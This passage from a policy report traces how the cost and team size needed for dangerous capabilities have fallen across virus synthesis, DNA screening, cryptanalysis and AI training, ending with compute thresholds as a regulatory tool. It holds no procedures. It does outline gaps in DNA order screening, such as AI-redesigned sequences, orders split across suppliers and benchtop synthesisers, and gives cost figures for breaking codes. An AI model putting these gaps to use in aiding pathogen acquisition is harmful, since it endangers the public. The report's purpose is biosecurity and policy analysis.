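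The 1918 influenza virus, which killed tens of millions of people, was harder to rebuild because nobody had its sequence. Jeffery Taubenberger's group spent about nine years recovering it from victims' preserved tissue. In 2005 a team from four American institutions used the sequence to rebuild the virus. As a precaution, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention allowed only one scientist, Terrence Tumpey, to carry out the final stage, which depended on years of work by others.

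David Evans's laboratory at the University of Alberta then built horsepox, a relative of smallpox that many virologists believed extinct. *Science* reported in 2017 that the project had cost about $100,000 and taken half a year, and the paper followed in 2018. The work caused alarm because smallpox, eradicated by 1980, has a genome of similar size. A World Health Organization advisory committee concluded that the work had not needed exceptional knowledge, money or time. But Evans had studied this family of viruses for decades.

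| Virus | Published | Authors | Bases | Time | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poliovirus | 2002 | 3 | 7,500 | About three years | $300,000 |
| PhiX174 | 2003 | 4 | 5,400 | Two weeks | None |
| 1918 influenza | 2005 | 11 | 13,000 | Nine years for the sequence, one summer for the final stage | None |
| Horsepox | 2018 | 3 | 212,000 | About six months | $100,000 |

The number of authors did not fall between poliovirus and horsepox, but the horsepox team built a genome 28 times as long in a sixth of the time and for a third of the money. Cost per base fell 85-fold, from $40 to about 47 cents. That is a factor of about 1.4 a year over the 14 years to 2016, when Evans's team built the horsepox genome. The true rate is uncertain because the poliovirus grant paid for a whole research project, while the horsepox figure is mostly the price of DNA.

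The projects also required different levels of capability. A group that could make poliovirus in 2002 could not have made horsepox, so the minimum for horsepox fell much further than the two totals suggest. By early 2020, a Swiss team could rebuild SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes Covid-19, within a week of receiving the synthetic DNA, but it was a large team of coronavirus specialists with a well-tested system.

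### The price of reading and writing DNA

Reading DNA became cheaper much faster than writing it. The US National Human Genome Research Institute put the cost of reading one human genome at about $95 million in September 2001 and $1,250 in October 2015, which means it fell by a factor of 2.2 a year. The fastest drop came after January 2008, when new types of machine cut the cost from about $3 million to under $10,000 in less than four years. After 2015 the cost fell by a factor of only 1.14 a year, and by 2022 the institute's figure was still about $525. Some companies have since advertised genome sequencing for around $100.

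Cheap DNA reading helps a group only if the sequence it wants is unpublished, and the sequences of most well-known viruses have been public for years, so the price of writing DNA matters more. The physicist Rob Carlson, who has tracked both prices since the early 2000s, found that made-to-order genes cost roughly $10 a base around 2000. By 2017 one large supplier charged less than ten cents. The price fell by a factor of about 1.3 a year, close to the rate from the virus projects. List prices for genes then changed little for years, and prices for short single strands had flattened even earlier.

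Chemistry explains some of this. The usual process for making DNA adds one base at a time, and an addition occasionally fails. If 99.5% of additions succeed, 37% of strands 200 bases long come out perfect, but fewer than 1% of strands 1,000 bases long do. Suppliers therefore make short strands, join them and check the result, and the cost of joining and checking has fallen more slowly than the cost of the chemistry.

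The flattening of prices has little effect on who can do the work, because the materials already cost so little. At seven cents a base, as much DNA as Wimmer's team needed costs about $500.

### A rich cult that failed at biology

Aum Shinrikyo, the cult led by Shoko Asahara, had far more money than Evans's laboratory. In the early 1990s it had about 10,000 members in Japan, assets that some estimates put at hundreds of millions of dollars, and recruits with science degrees from good universities. A former graduate student in biology ran its biological weapons programme. Between 1990 and 1995 the cult repeatedly tried to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax in and around Tokyo, but investigators have found no deaths from these attempts. Genetic tests later matched its anthrax to a harmless strain that vets use as a vaccine.

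The cult had more success with chemical weapons. It used the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo underground in 1995, killing more than 20 people in all. But analysts estimate that the chemical programme cost about $30 million, and its main plant never produced sarin on the scale Asahara wanted.

Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed imprisoned members for a 2011 study, traced much of the failure to how the cult worked. Its hierarchy made it easy to start and fund a weapons programme but hard to report that it was failing. Secrecy kept out people who might have spotted mistakes, and the cult valued loyalty over competence.

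Aum is a single case, so it can't establish a general rule. A better-run group with the same money might have succeeded, and some of Aum's errors look like bad luck or carelessness that another group would avoid. But the case does show that a group can have enough money, equipment and graduates and still lack the capability.

### Tacit knowledge and organisation

Kathleen Vogel and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who study weapons programmes, argue more broadly from cases like this that the minimum needed to build a biological weapon depends less on materials than on an organisation in which people with different skills work together for years, and on *tacit knowledge*, practical skill that people learn by doing and can't fully write down.

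Vogel's interviews about the poliovirus experiment suggested that making a virus from mail-order DNA still took specialized skill, although many commentators had taken the experiment as proof that anyone could now do it. One essential step depended on a preparation that even trained people struggled to make from written instructions. Wimmer's laboratory had built up the skill over many years, and others could not learn it from the method in the published paper.

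Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) makes the same case for states. The Soviet Union had already developed an anthrax weapon when it moved production to a new plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. The plant had written procedures, plenty of money and experienced staff from older sites, but it still needed years to get the process working. An outsider with only the documents should find it even harder than the original developer did.

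The FBI concluded that one man, Bruce Ivins, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. Ivins had worked on anthrax at a US Army laboratory for about two decades. He died before any trial, and a National Research Council panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, one skilled person was enough to carry out the attack, but his expertise, equipment and bacteria came from his years at the laboratory.

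### Buying the skill instead

Critics of this argument reply that biotechnology companies sell products that replace tacit skill. Kits replace procedures that once took students months to master. Contract laboratories run experiments for a fee, and in automated ones, robots follow instructions that customers send over the internet. Synthetic DNA is the best example. Wimmer's team had to assemble a genome from short pieces, whereas Evans's team bought long stretches ready-made and could concentrate on the steps that required knowledge of poxviruses.

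The 2025 laboratory trial partly supports this reply, because a few novices completed its central tasks without AI. Most did not, so choosing the right product and working out what went wrong evidently still take some skill. A kit also removes only the difficulty its maker designed it to remove, and companies have little reason to sell convenient products for the parts of weapons work that have no peaceful use.

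How many people already have enough skill is a matter of judgement. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated the share of three groups who could make a virus in a laboratory:

| Group | People | Could make a virus now | With strong AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorates in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 20% | 40% |
| Bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics | 20 million | 1% | 11% |
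| Others | 200 million | 0.1% | 1% |

After allowing for people the authorities would catch or stop, Righetti's simulation gave a median of 89,000 capable individuals, with a 90% interval from 23,000 to 405,000. Multiplying the central guesses together gives about three times that median, so the figure is only a rough order of magnitude. In the scenario with AI, which assumes that models also help plan an attack, the median rises to 981,000.

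The yearly chance that a lone attacker starts an epidemic rises less steeply, from 0.15% to 1.0%, partly because Righetti thinks the newly capable people are less likely to try than laboratory biologists. The median estimates among eleven reviewers, six of them subject experts and five experienced forecasters, were 0.1% and 0.6%. These are estimates for a hypothetical AI system, and everyone gave very wide ranges.

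If Righetti's figure of 89,000 is even roughly right, tens of thousands of people have had the technical ability for years without causing an epidemic. Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would probably doubt that figure. Anyone who accepts it has to explain the lack of an epidemic by a shortage of people who want to cause one. That is less reassuring than a shortage of ability, because a few determined people could change it.

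Someone who has learned a technique can also use it unobserved, whereas someone who buys the work has to tell a supplier what to make. Most of the newer controls rely on that disclosure.

### Lists, licences and screened orders

The oldest controls apply to organisms. Governments keep lists of dangerous agents, such as the US list of "select agents", and restrict who may hold, ship or export them. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an American microbiologist with links to white supremacists, bought plague bacteria by post from a culture collection. Congress responded in 1996 with rules on transfers, and after the anthrax letters it required laboratories that hold listed agents to register and their staff to pass security checks. This licensing works well if a dangerous organism can come only from another laboratory or from nature.

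Synthetic DNA could let someone obtain a pathogen's genetic material without access to a stored sample. In 2006 a commercial supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA without properly vetting the buyer (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026, *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*). Suppliers and governments settled on *screening* to address the risk. The supplier compares each ordered sequence with known dangerous ones, checks who the customer is, and holds or refuses an order that raises concern. Private groups wrote the first screening software in the mid-2000s, and the US government followed with voluntary guidance in 2010 (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*).

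Screening is still not a general legal duty in the United States, Britain or the European Union.

| Place | Status in early December 2026 | Who has to comply | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Federal policy issued on 5 November 2026, in full force from October 2027 | Recipients of federal life-science funding, who must buy from approved suppliers | Loss of funding, with up to five years' ineligibility |
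| Britain | Guidance since October 2024 | Nobody | None |
| European Union | Regulation proposed in December 2025, adoption expected in 2027 | If adopted, every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | Up to 5% of annual global revenue |

The American policy replaced a 2024 framework under which suppliers mostly certified their own compliance. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, approved suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with a system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, confirm who their customers are, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will also test the systems with mock attacks. A violation by one researcher can count against their whole university.

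British ministers are considering changing existing law to require screening, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026). The EU's plan is the broadest of the three, but health ministers held their first debate on the regulation only in June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive and opens discussions*. EESC (2026), an opinion from the EU's advisory committee of employers, unions and civil groups, recommends going further and licensing the buyers of sensitive products, as governments do for the ingredients of illegal drugs.

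### Gaps in the screening

The largest gap in US policy is privately funded work. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about 25% of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. A lone attacker is unlikely to seek a federal grant, so the policy affects that person only if suppliers choose to screen all their customers. Some suppliers don't, and the advocacy group ARI (2026) cites tests in which several American companies sent fragments of listed viruses to home addresses without asking any questions. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, are meant to extend the policy to the rest of the market.

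Screening is less widespread abroad. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that outsiders can identify screening at only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers. This overstates the problem, because large companies handle most orders and many of them, including major Chinese ones, screen voluntarily. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American buyers make 30% to 40% of purchases worldwide. They argue that a screening requirement for anyone selling to the US market could cover about half of all orders.

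But an attacker needs only one careless supplier. Sentinel Bio, which funds work on this problem, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030 (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If there were still 700 suppliers, up to 140 would not do so, so Sentinel Bio also wants to keep it hard for an attacker to find out which ones they are.

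Screening can also miss a dangerous order. Most systems look for sequences that resemble known pathogens and toxins, and The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* warns that AI can redesign a sequence so that it keeps its function but loses the resemblance. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on the new policy, MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt worries about buyers who spread short orders across several suppliers. No single supplier can detect that from its own records. In the same report, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University says that people can modify existing DNA in many ways without ordering a whole genome.

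A *benchtop synthesiser* prints DNA in the customer's own laboratory, so no supplier examines the order. The new American policy tries to put that check inside the machine, which must refuse any job that a verified screening system hasn't authorised. The policy allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST verifies. It covers only new machines, and Gronvall points to the many already in use. The policy encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to buy these back or exchange them.

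For now the machines weaken screening less than they might, because most print only short pieces of DNA, and joining those into a working genome takes the kind of skill that Vogel described. If later machines print whole genes reliably, that protection will shrink, and safety will depend mostly on the lock inside the machine. Computer users have long defeated locks on equipment they own, so the makers' control over chemical supplies may matter as much as the lock.

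### How closely AI follows

AI has repeated the first half of this history, but faster. In both fields, a pioneer paid for the discovery and published enough for others to follow, and suppliers then turned the hard parts into products. The cost of the virus projects fell by a factor of roughly 1.4 a year, and at that rate a thousandfold fall takes about 20 years. The cost of the GPT-2 rebuilds fell by a factor of 2.5 a year, which shortens that to seven and a half years. The price of writing DNA also reached a plateau, but the cost of matching an older AI model has not yet done so.

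Biotechnology and AI differ most in how easily others can copy a result. Staff at Stepnogorsk struggled for years with a process that their own colleagues had already mastered. Copied model weights work the same way on any suitable computer and keep every ability the developer trained into them, including those nobody could describe in writing. A frontier model is still hard to build because the work takes tacit knowledge, but once the weights are public, others can use the model without that knowledge.

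A virus's sequence is as easy to copy as a model's weights, but it does nothing until someone synthesizes it. An attacker therefore has to order DNA from a supplier, who can learn something from the order. Someone who downloads a model needs only computers to run it, and the owner of a rented computer learns very little about what the customer intends. Whether any step in obtaining an AI capability could serve the same purpose as a DNA order is a separate policy question.

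Someone who gets biological advice from an AI model still has to obtain the DNA. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with executives of DNA companies, signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening of DNA orders in the United States, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). In the letter, which GEN's *Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* reproduces, the signatories also ask suppliers to record every order so that investigators could trace a threat that screening missed. A DNA supplier can refuse an order even if the buyer runs the AI model on their own computer, where the AI company can't refuse their requests.

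## Cryptography: how the cost of making and breaking codes fell

Cryptography resembles AI more closely than biology does, because making a code takes only mathematics, software and a computer, whereas making a dangerous virus takes DNA, which a supplier can refuse to sell. Making a strong code and breaking one are different jobs, so each has its own minimum group size. In the 1990s the American government worried mostly that anyone could make a code its agencies couldn't read, while banks and others with something to protect worried about who could break their codes.

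### From state agencies to one programmer

Until the mid-1970s, most people who could design strong codes worked for agencies such as America's National Security Agency (NSA) and Britain's GCHQ. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at GCHQ, found a practical way for two people to communicate secretly without first sharing a key. GCHQ kept it secret until 1997. But in 1977, about four years after Cocks's discovery, three academics at MIT, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, found the same method independently and published it. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* describes their system, RSA, as the first practical one of its kind available to the public.

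In RSA, the recipient picks two large prime numbers, *p* and *q*, and publishes their product *N* along with a number *e*. The recipient keeps a third number, *d*, private, chosen so that *ed* leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1). A sender turns a message *m* into

*c* = *m*<sup>*e*</sup> mod *N*,

where "mod *N*" means the remainder after dividing by *N*, and the recipient recovers it as *m* = *c*<sup>*d*</sup> mod *N*. With *p* = 3, *q* = 11, *e* = 3 and *d* = 7, the message 4 becomes 64 mod 33, or 31, and 31<sup>7</sup> mod 33 gives 4 again. Anyone who can split 33 into 3 and 11 can work out *d*. Real keys are safe because *N* has more than 600 digits and nobody knows a fast way to factor it on an ordinary computer.

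In 1991 one programmer, Phil Zimmermann, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that encrypted email and files on a home computer, in about half a year. He relied on other people's research. PGP used RSA, and when the cipher he had designed to go with it turned out to be weak, he replaced it in the next version with one from researchers in Switzerland. As with Karpathy's one-person rebuild of GPT-2, the smallest group able to do the work fell to one person because others had published the hard parts.

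### What it has cost to break a code

The table covers attacks on DES, SHA-1 and RSA. DES, the American government's encryption standard from 1977, had a 56-bit key, so an attacker could try all 2<sup>56</sup> possibilities, about 72 quadrillion. SHA-1 turns any file into a short fingerprint, which people sign in place of the file. An attacker who finds two files with the same fingerprint can get one signed and substitute the other. The remaining rows concern RSA, and all but the last involve factoring *N*. A core-year is one processor core running for a year, and a GPU-year is one graphics chip running for a year.

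| Target | Date | Team | Cost or computing | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DES | 1998 | EFF and two small companies | Machine under $250,000 | 56 hours |
| DES | 2006 | Researchers at two German universities | Machine about $10,000 | About 9 days on average |
| DES | 2012 | Two security researchers selling a service | About $200 per key | About a day |
| DES | About 2017 | One person with free software | Gaming card about $1,000 | 15 days on average |
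| SHA-1 | 2017 | Five researchers in Amsterdam and at Google | At least $110,000 | Not given |
| SHA-1, harder attack | 2020 | Two researchers | $75,000 | Two months |
| RSA, 512 bits | 1999 | An international team | About 300 computers | Seven months |
| RSA, 512 bits | 2009 | One calculator hobbyist | A home computer | 73 days |
| RSA, 512 bits | 2015 | Six researchers at one university | $75 | Four hours |
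| RSA, 768 bits | 2009 | Thirteen researchers | Almost 2,000 core-years | Over two years |
| RSA, 829 bits | 2020 | Six researchers | 2,700 core-years | A few months |
| RSA, 862 bits | September 2026 | One engineer with AI agents | $414,000 | Two weeks |
| RSA, 896 bits | September 2026 | One researcher with Claude | 30 GPU-years | Ten days |
| RSA signatures, 1,024 bits | November 2026 | Google DeepMind's AI agents and human experts | Not given | Weeks of research |

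The DES rows give the clearest measure of how fast costs fell. EFF's machine found its key in 56 hours, which was lucky, since the average search would have taken about four and a half days. Multiplying each machine's price by its average search time gives a rough cost per key, which fell about 75-fold between 1998 and 2017, or 1.3× a year. The cost of rebuilding GPT-2 fell faster, by 2.5× a year, because people who rebuild AI models gain from better methods as well as cheaper chips. Nobody found a practical shortcut through DES, so attackers gained only from cheaper chips.

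SHA-1 became easier to break mainly because methods improved. Between 2013 and 2020, mathematicians cut the operations needed for the harder attack, in which the attacker can choose how each of the two files begins, from about 2<sup>77</sup> to 2<sup>63</sup>, a factor of more than ten thousand. Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin used this attack to make two PGP keys under different names, so that a signature certifying one was also valid for the other.

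Factoring has gained from both. *cuda-mpqs*, a program by two academics, factors a 330-bit number in 85 seconds on a gaming graphics card. In 1991, factoring the same number took days on a parallel supercomputer.

The number of people needed to set a factoring record has fallen faster than the cost. *Integer factorization records* credits the 768-bit result to four research institutes and earlier record-holders. Schneier (2020) reports in *RSA-250 Factored* that the 829-bit computation used tens of thousands of machines around the world. Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, then factored the 862-bit number RSA-260 under his own name. He used a known algorithm and existing free software, and Cognition's coding agents helped him move the heavy computation onto graphics chips, as kjfriedo explains in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*. Lu estimates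 that this made the main stage about ten times cheaper than the best publicly known method.

Sixteen days later Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, announced in *RSA-896* (2026) that he had factored a larger number with Claude. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) puts the computing at about 30 GPU-years, which would cost roughly $900,000 at the price Lu assumed. Weis used idle chips, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026). Lu and Weis both worked for companies with large clusters. A lone outsider could have copied their methods but would have struggled to pay for the computing.

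The November result on 1,024-bit keys is less direct, because nobody publicly factored one. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the agents and cryptographers found cheaper ways to forge signatures and factor keys of that size, while keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. The research took weeks, according to *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (Digg, 2026). *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026) reports a 3.5-fold cut in computing cost and four billion queries for a single forgery. If each query requires a signature from a device that signs 1,000 times a second, one forgery would take about 46 days of continuous signing.

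### Why longer keys kept defenders ahead

Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of possible keys, and so the work of trying them all, but adds almost no work for the user. AES, the standard that replaced DES, has keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits. Moving from 128 to 256 bits adds about 40% to the work of encryption and multiplies the work of a brute-force search by 2<sup>128</sup>.

If computing gets 1.4 times cheaper each year, adding one bit to a key offsets about two years of an attacker's progress. The shortest AES key is 72 bits longer than the DES key, which offsets nearly 150 years of progress. Even if attack costs fell tenfold every year, the same rate as Ho's best guess for the training compute of AI models, defenders would need to add only log<sub>2</sub> 10, or about 3.3, bits a year to keep up.

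RSA needs much longer keys, because factoring *N* is far quicker than trying every possible divisor. The best known method for large numbers, the number field sieve, takes roughly

exp[1.923 · (ln *N*)<sup>1/3</sup> · (ln ln *N*)<sup>2/3</sup>]

steps. By this formula, going from 1,024 to 2,048 bits makes factoring about a billion times harder, so it takes some 34 extra bits to double the attacker's work. NIST, the American standards agency, treats a 3,072-bit RSA key as equal to a 128-bit AES key, and a 15,360-bit one as equal to 256 bits. Decryption time grows with roughly the cube of the key length, so the longer RSA key is about 125 times slower to use. That is why many systems have switched to elliptic curves, a different kind of mathematics with much shorter keys, as Lawrence notes in *quadratic sieve*.

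Cook estimates in *New RSA number factored* (2026) that breaking a 2,048-bit key would still take about ten billion times as much effort as factoring RSA-260. At Lu's prices, that would cost about $4 quadrillion, more than thirty times the world's annual economic output. If chips got 1.4 times cheaper each year, the cost would take 68 years to fall to Lu's $414,000. This assumes that nobody finds a better algorithm or builds a large quantum computer.

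### Retiring weak codes on a schedule

Cryptographers could predict when a code would become unsafe because the cost of known attacks fell fairly steadily. In 2012 Jesse Walker, a cryptographer at Intel, projected that a SHA-1 collision would cost $173,000 by 2018 and $43,000 by 2021. The real attacks cost close to what he projected, at $110,000 or more in 2017 and $75,000 for a harder version in 2020, and nobody has forecast the cost of an AI capability that well.

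| Code | Official retirement in the United States | First public break |
|---|---|---|
| DES | 2005 | 1997 |
| SHA-1, for new signatures | End of 2013 | 2017 |
| RSA with 1,024 bits, for new signatures | End of 2013 | No key factored in public by December 2026 |
| RSA with 2,048 bits | Planned for 2030 to 2035 | None in public |

The US government was too slow to replace the DES cipher. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two pioneers of public-key cryptography, warned in 1977 that a $20 million machine could break it in about a day. The government kept endorsing it, and in 1997 volunteers broke a DES key with thousands of ordinary computers. The damage was limited because users could run DES three times with different keys until its replacement, AES, was ready in 2001. NIST acted earlier on short RSA keys and SHA-1, in SHA-1's case three years before the first collision.

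Old systems can remain in use after an official cutoff date. In 2026 Matthew McPherrin factored the RSA keys of a 1990s certificate authority, an organisation that confirms websites' identities, according to the newsletter TLDR Dev (2026). A new key also can't protect messages that somebody has already recorded. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026) describes this as the main risk for ordinary users, because an eavesdropper can store encrypted traffic now and decrypt it when a method becomes available.

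### The fight over exporting encryption

American law classed strong encryption as a munition, so a company needed a licence to export it. In the early 1990s the government readily approved exports of mass-market software only if its keys were about 40 bits long. EFF's machine could have tried every 40-bit key in 12 seconds.

PGP reached other countries within months of its release. Federal investigators spent three years looking into whether Zimmermann had exported a munition, then closed the case in January 1996 without charges. Printed books were exempt from the export rules, so in 1997 PGP's makers published the source code of a new version on paper. About 70 volunteers in Europe spent over 1,000 hours scanning and correcting more than 6,000 pages, then released the program legally outside the United States.

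The White House tried a different approach in 1993 with the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls strongly but let the government decrypt them. Two agencies would each hold half of every chip's key. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could keep the encryption and block the government's access. The chip checked its government access code with only 16 bits, so a user could try random fake codes until one passed, which took about 42 minutes on average. Few people bought Clipper phones, and the government soon dropped the scheme.

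Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued the US government over its export rules in 1995 because he wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a district judge held in 1996 that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. A panel of appeal judges agreed in 1999, but the court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case. Before the rehearing, in January 2000, the government changed its rules to let companies export most consumer encryption of any strength after one review, and to let anyone post source code online after notifying officials. The case added to the pressure for this change but set no binding precedent at the appeal level.

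The controls failed to keep strong encryption from determined foreigners. A 1999 survey by George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The controls also did lasting harm, because software makers built in weak 512-bit "export" keys. In 2015, researchers found that about a quarter of secure web servers still accepted these keys, years after a hobbyist had shown that one home computer could break one.

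The controls did, however, delay strong encryption for people who weren't looking for it. Most computer users relied on whatever encryption came with their browser, and for much of the 1990s that was the weak international version, even for many Americans. The NSA may have gained nearly a decade of easily readable traffic, but the evidence on how much that was worth is secret. Inconvenience probably accounts for some of the delay too. When Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar tested PGP on 12 people in 1999, only four managed to sign and encrypt an email correctly within 90 minutes, and encrypted messaging became common only when phone apps turned it on by default in the 2010s.

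The export controls on encryption delayed average users but barely delayed small, motivated groups. Whether they succeeded therefore depends on whom they were meant to stop. Small, motivated groups are the main worry with dangerous AI capabilities, so the encryption record offers little support for export controls on AI models.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Encryption software and model weights are equally easy to copy, so nobody can recall published weights, just as nobody could recall PGP once it was on foreign computers. The legal position may differ. The judges in Bernstein's case protected source code partly because programmers read it and use it to exchange ideas, and nobody can read a model's weights in that way.

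The larger difference is that most dangerous AI capabilities have no known defence equivalent to a longer key. Adding ten bits to a key makes a brute-force attack about a thousand times more work, with almost no extra work for the defender. But a hospital that doubles its security budget doesn't make each break-in a thousand times harder, and no simple change to a vaccine makes every future pathogen harder to design. Defenders in those fields have to match the attackers' progress with comparable effort. Cryptography coped with the shrinking minimum group size because of an unusual piece of mathematics, so its example gives little reason to expect other fields to cope as well.

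AI has now begun to attack that mathematics. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that its Mythos Preview model had found a weakness in HAWK, a candidate for NIST's next generation of digital signatures. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) reports that, for HAWK's smallest test version, the flaw cut the work of recovering a key from 2<sup>64</sup> operations to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million. The model worked largely alone for about 60 hours. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme.

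Mythos Preview also improved an attack on a weakened version of AES. The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms* reports that the model first refused the task as impossible, then worked on it for three days with only a few further prompts, at a cost of about $100,000 in model use. Neither result affected a system in use, but they suggest that the smallest group able to discover a new attack may have shrunk from a team with years of specialist training to one researcher with a strong model and $100,000.

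Standards bodies are already choosing replacements for RSA and elliptic curves, because a large quantum computer would break both. Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* records that the estimated size of a machine able to break a 2,048-bit RSA key fell from a billion qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) in 2012 to 20 million in 2019. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University quoted in Willison (2026), thinks this is a good time for AI to find flaws in the candidates, because a flaw found now does less harm than one found after the world has adopted the code. His exception is the case where AI undermines all the hard problems that codes rely on.

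On 30 November, Anthropic published an attack that bears on that exception. The attack, found by a research model, is on a type of lattice problem related to those behind NIST's main post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers who review such discoveries, found that the attack needs a large quantum computer and vastly more computation than earlier attacks, so it threatens nothing in practice. But the number of steps it needs grows only quasi-polynomially with the size of the problem. For example, if two attacks both need 2<sup>100</sup> steps at size 1,024, doubling the size raises this to 2<sup>200</sup> for an attack that grows exponentially, but only to 2<sup>121</sup> for one that grows as *n*<sup>log<sub>2</sub> *n*</sup>. Defenders can still make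 the second attack impractical by increasing the size, but each increase adds much less security. CIRG recommends continuing the move to the new standards at their highest security levels, and standardising more designs that don't share the same mathematics.

Two days later the NSA urged an immediate move to post-quantum codes, for a different reason. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) explained on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The new NIST standards are unaffected. Stone (2026) reports in *Has AI Broken RSA-2048 Encryption?* that the companies are withholding their methods, and that American agencies named no algorithm and saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Outsiders therefore can't tell how much cheaper an attack has become.

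These discoveries put the old timetable in doubt. NIST plans to discourage 2,048-bit RSA from 2030 and ban it from 2035, according to the monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI now intend to finish migrating their own systems in the first half of 2027. Two companies independently found weaknesses within months of each other, so a third probably can too. Nobody has measured how far open-weight models trail in this skill. If the lag is under a year, as it is in hacking, people could download a model able to find such weaknesses by late 2027, more than two years before NIST's first date.

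## Rules that limit training and access to models

Most AI capabilities have no defence as easy as lengthening an encryption key, so governments and companies have tried to control who can train strong models and who can use them. Each rule depends on a *chokepoint*, a scarce input or step that a group needs and that a regulator can monitor or block. The rule stops working for a capability once the smallest group able to obtain that capability can avoid the chokepoint.

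### Compute thresholds

A *compute threshold* is a legal cutoff set at a stated amount of training compute. The chokepoint is the training run, on the assumption that a dangerous model requires a very large one. The costs in the table are based on the earlier rental price of $17 million for 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

| Rule | Threshold in FLOP | Cost of a run that size | Main duties above the threshold |
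|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10<sup>23</sup> | $170,000 | Documentation and a copyright policy |
| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | 10<sup>25</sup> | $17 million | Safety testing, incident reports, protection of the weights |
| California's frontier AI law | 10<sup>26</sup> | $170 million | Published safety plans, incident reports |
| South Korea's AI law | 10<sup>26</sup> | $170 million | Risk assessment and incident handling |

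None of these laws bans a training run. California applies its strictest requirements only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, on the assumption that the developers worth regulating are large companies.

A compute threshold must fall as fast as software improves to keep covering the same capability. If the required compute falls by a factor of *a* each year, a threshold that starts at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP should be 10<sup>25</sup> · *a*<sup>−*t*</sup> after *t* years. The table shows two of the earlier rates, with costs at today's chip prices.

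| Years later | Threshold if *a* is 3 | Cost of that run | Threshold if *a* is 10 | Cost of that run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | $5.7 million | 10<sup>24</sup> | $1.7 million |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> | $630,000 | 10<sup>22</sup> | $17,000 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10<sup>22</sup> | $70,000 | 10<sup>20</sup> | $170 |

A threshold this low covers people whom nobody meant to regulate. Many university laboratories and start-ups can afford a $70,000 training run. A threshold of 10<sup>20</sup> would cover even the language model that one person trained as an evening project for about $1,000. Proper safety tests would cost these developers far more than the training did, since Amazon needed 527 participants for its trial of attack planning alone.

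A fixed compute threshold is still useful. Leading developers keep increasing their training compute, so the first group to reach a new general capability is usually far above the threshold. The law then requires that group to test the model and report problems while few others can build a similar one, and officials learn what smaller groups may be able to do a few years later. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, similarly describes thresholds as an "initial filter" for models that may pose a high risk.

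The EU's compute threshold for systemic risk misses some important models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> for gpt-oss-120b. Both are strong open-weight models that fall below the threshold. The European Commission can add such models to the systemic-risk list, but it must first identify them. Specialised biological models are even further below the threshold. AlphaFold, for example, took 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP to train.

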